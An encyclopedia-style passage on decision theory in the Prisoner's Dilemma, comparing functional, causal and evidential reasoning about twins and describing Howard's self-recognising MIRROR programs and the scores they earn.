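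Row and a copy run the same decision procedure, so if Row is a functional reasoner, Row asks what that procedure should output. If it outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and Row gets 2, and if it outputs "defect", both defect and Row gets 1. Row therefore cooperates, though neither player influences the other. Formally, a causal reasoner draws a diagram of what causes what, changes the point that represents their own act, and follows the arrows from there, none of which leads to the copy's act. A functional reasoner instead changes the point that represents the procedure's output, which has arrows leading to both acts.

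Leslie (1991) had made a similar suggestion about a person with an exact double in another half of the universe. If the person throws a stone, the double is certain to throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and thinks it is as good as real causation for getting things done.

Evidential and functional reasoners both cooperate with a perfect copy, but they disagree about other correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential reasoner avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion isn't computing anyone's decision. Similarly, suppose Row and Column match 80% of the time only because the same lesion inclines both to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, an evidential reasoner who relies on that figure cooperates,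 and a functional reasoner defects. Suppose instead that Column runs Row's procedure with probability *c* and otherwise chooses independently of Row. Cooperating then gains a point with probability *c* and loses one with probability 1 − *c*, so it is the better choice when *c* is more than one half.

Functional decision theory keeps Davis's comparison between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and his assumption that players care only about their own payoffs. It also gives the comparison a justification that his argument lacked, since Row is choosing an output that both players share. But it does not assume that rationality alone guarantees matching choices. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow that two species might independently arrive at the same decision theory, which would link their choices. Davis's players would be in much the same position only if being rational determined which procedure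 they used, so his argument would again need its uniqueness premise.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that if the procedure in fact outputs "defect", Row has to imagine a mathematical impossibility, namely that it outputs "cooperate". In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Row could equally conclude that the copy would cooperate or that it would defect.

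Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that it lacks a good account of such reasoning. They consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians can reason about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This is a fair reply while Row is still deliberating and doesn't know the output, but it is less help to someone who has finished and wants to know why the other answer would have been worse. Schwarz suggests imagining only that one is the kind of agent who cooperates here. This avoids the impossibility, since such agents could exist. A copy of such an agent would cooperate too.

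Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that functional reasoners do better. In Schwarz's version of the twin case, two functional reasoners would serve one year each, while two causal reasoners would serve five years each. Schwarz replies that whether they do better depends on how one measures success. A player with a functional twin starts in a better position than a player with a causal twin, and either player would get a shorter sentence by confessing if the twin's choice stayed the same.

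According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), which decision theory performs best depends on further assumptions. Causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory if agents have correct models of their situation and their decision theory affects their payoff only through their own act. The second condition seems to fail when someone makes Column by copying Row, because Row's way of deciding then also affects Row's payoff through Column's choice.

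In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), identical AI agents cooperate by evidential reasoning, which doesn't require them to imagine anything impossible. Each agent expects its copy to make the same decision and prefers the outcome in which both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent already certain it will defect can't reason this way. It gives cooperating a probability of zero, so it can't work out what to expect given that it cooperates.

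### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Howard sidesteps the dispute about rationality by replacing the players with computer programs. Each program reads the text of its opponent's program before it moves. One type always defects. Another, which Howard calls MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. MIRROR doesn't need to simulate its opponent, so it avoids an endless regress.

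A program can check for its own text without containing an infinite series of copies of itself. Howard writes the program as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that its opponent's text begins with the quoted instructions and then repeats them in quotation marks.

Suppose five MIRROR programs and five constant defectors each play every other program once. Each MIRROR program scores 13 points: 2 from each of its four games against copies and 1 from each of its five games against defectors. Each defector scores 9, with 1 point from each of its nine games. Defectors can't exploit a MIRROR program, because MIRROR cooperates only with programs that are certain to cooperate back.

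This supports a policy of recognising copies, which even a causal decision theorist can endorse. The dominance argument holds the opponent's move fixed, but here a program's text affects what its opponents do. An author who swapped one MIRROR program for a constant defector would cause the other four to defect against it, and that entry's score would drop from 13 to 9. Twins in separate cells can't read each other's reasoning, so the model doesn't show that a causal reasoner should cooperate once the game has begun.

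The policy is also fragile. Howard notes that adding a few spaces to a program, and changing the quoted text to match, produces a new type that cooperates with its own copies but not with the original. The scores below show what happens when the five MIRROR programs come in different versions.

| The five MIRROR programs | Score of each | Score of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 13 | 9 |
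| Three of one version, two of another | 11 and 10 | 9 |
| Five different versions | 9 | 9 |

All five would still follow the same policy in any ordinary sense, but the test compares their texts. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of their code could differ. But stray spaces in that subroutine would cause the same problem, and a looser test might accept a program that looks right and then defects.

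Program authors could avoid the problem by all submitting the same text, but they would have to coordinate on which text to submit. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) applies functional decision theory to authors' choices of what to submit, in a different game whose programs can also read each other. Unlike selfish prisoners, the program authors in this game want the highest total welfare. Each asks what authors with the same goal and evidence should submit, rather than taking the others' submissions as given. The answer is a program that is altruistic only under certain conditions, and authors who respond individually to the programs they expect others to submit reach the same conclusion.

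Howard also describes two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. Each has to recognise the other's text, but the programs don't have to be alike.
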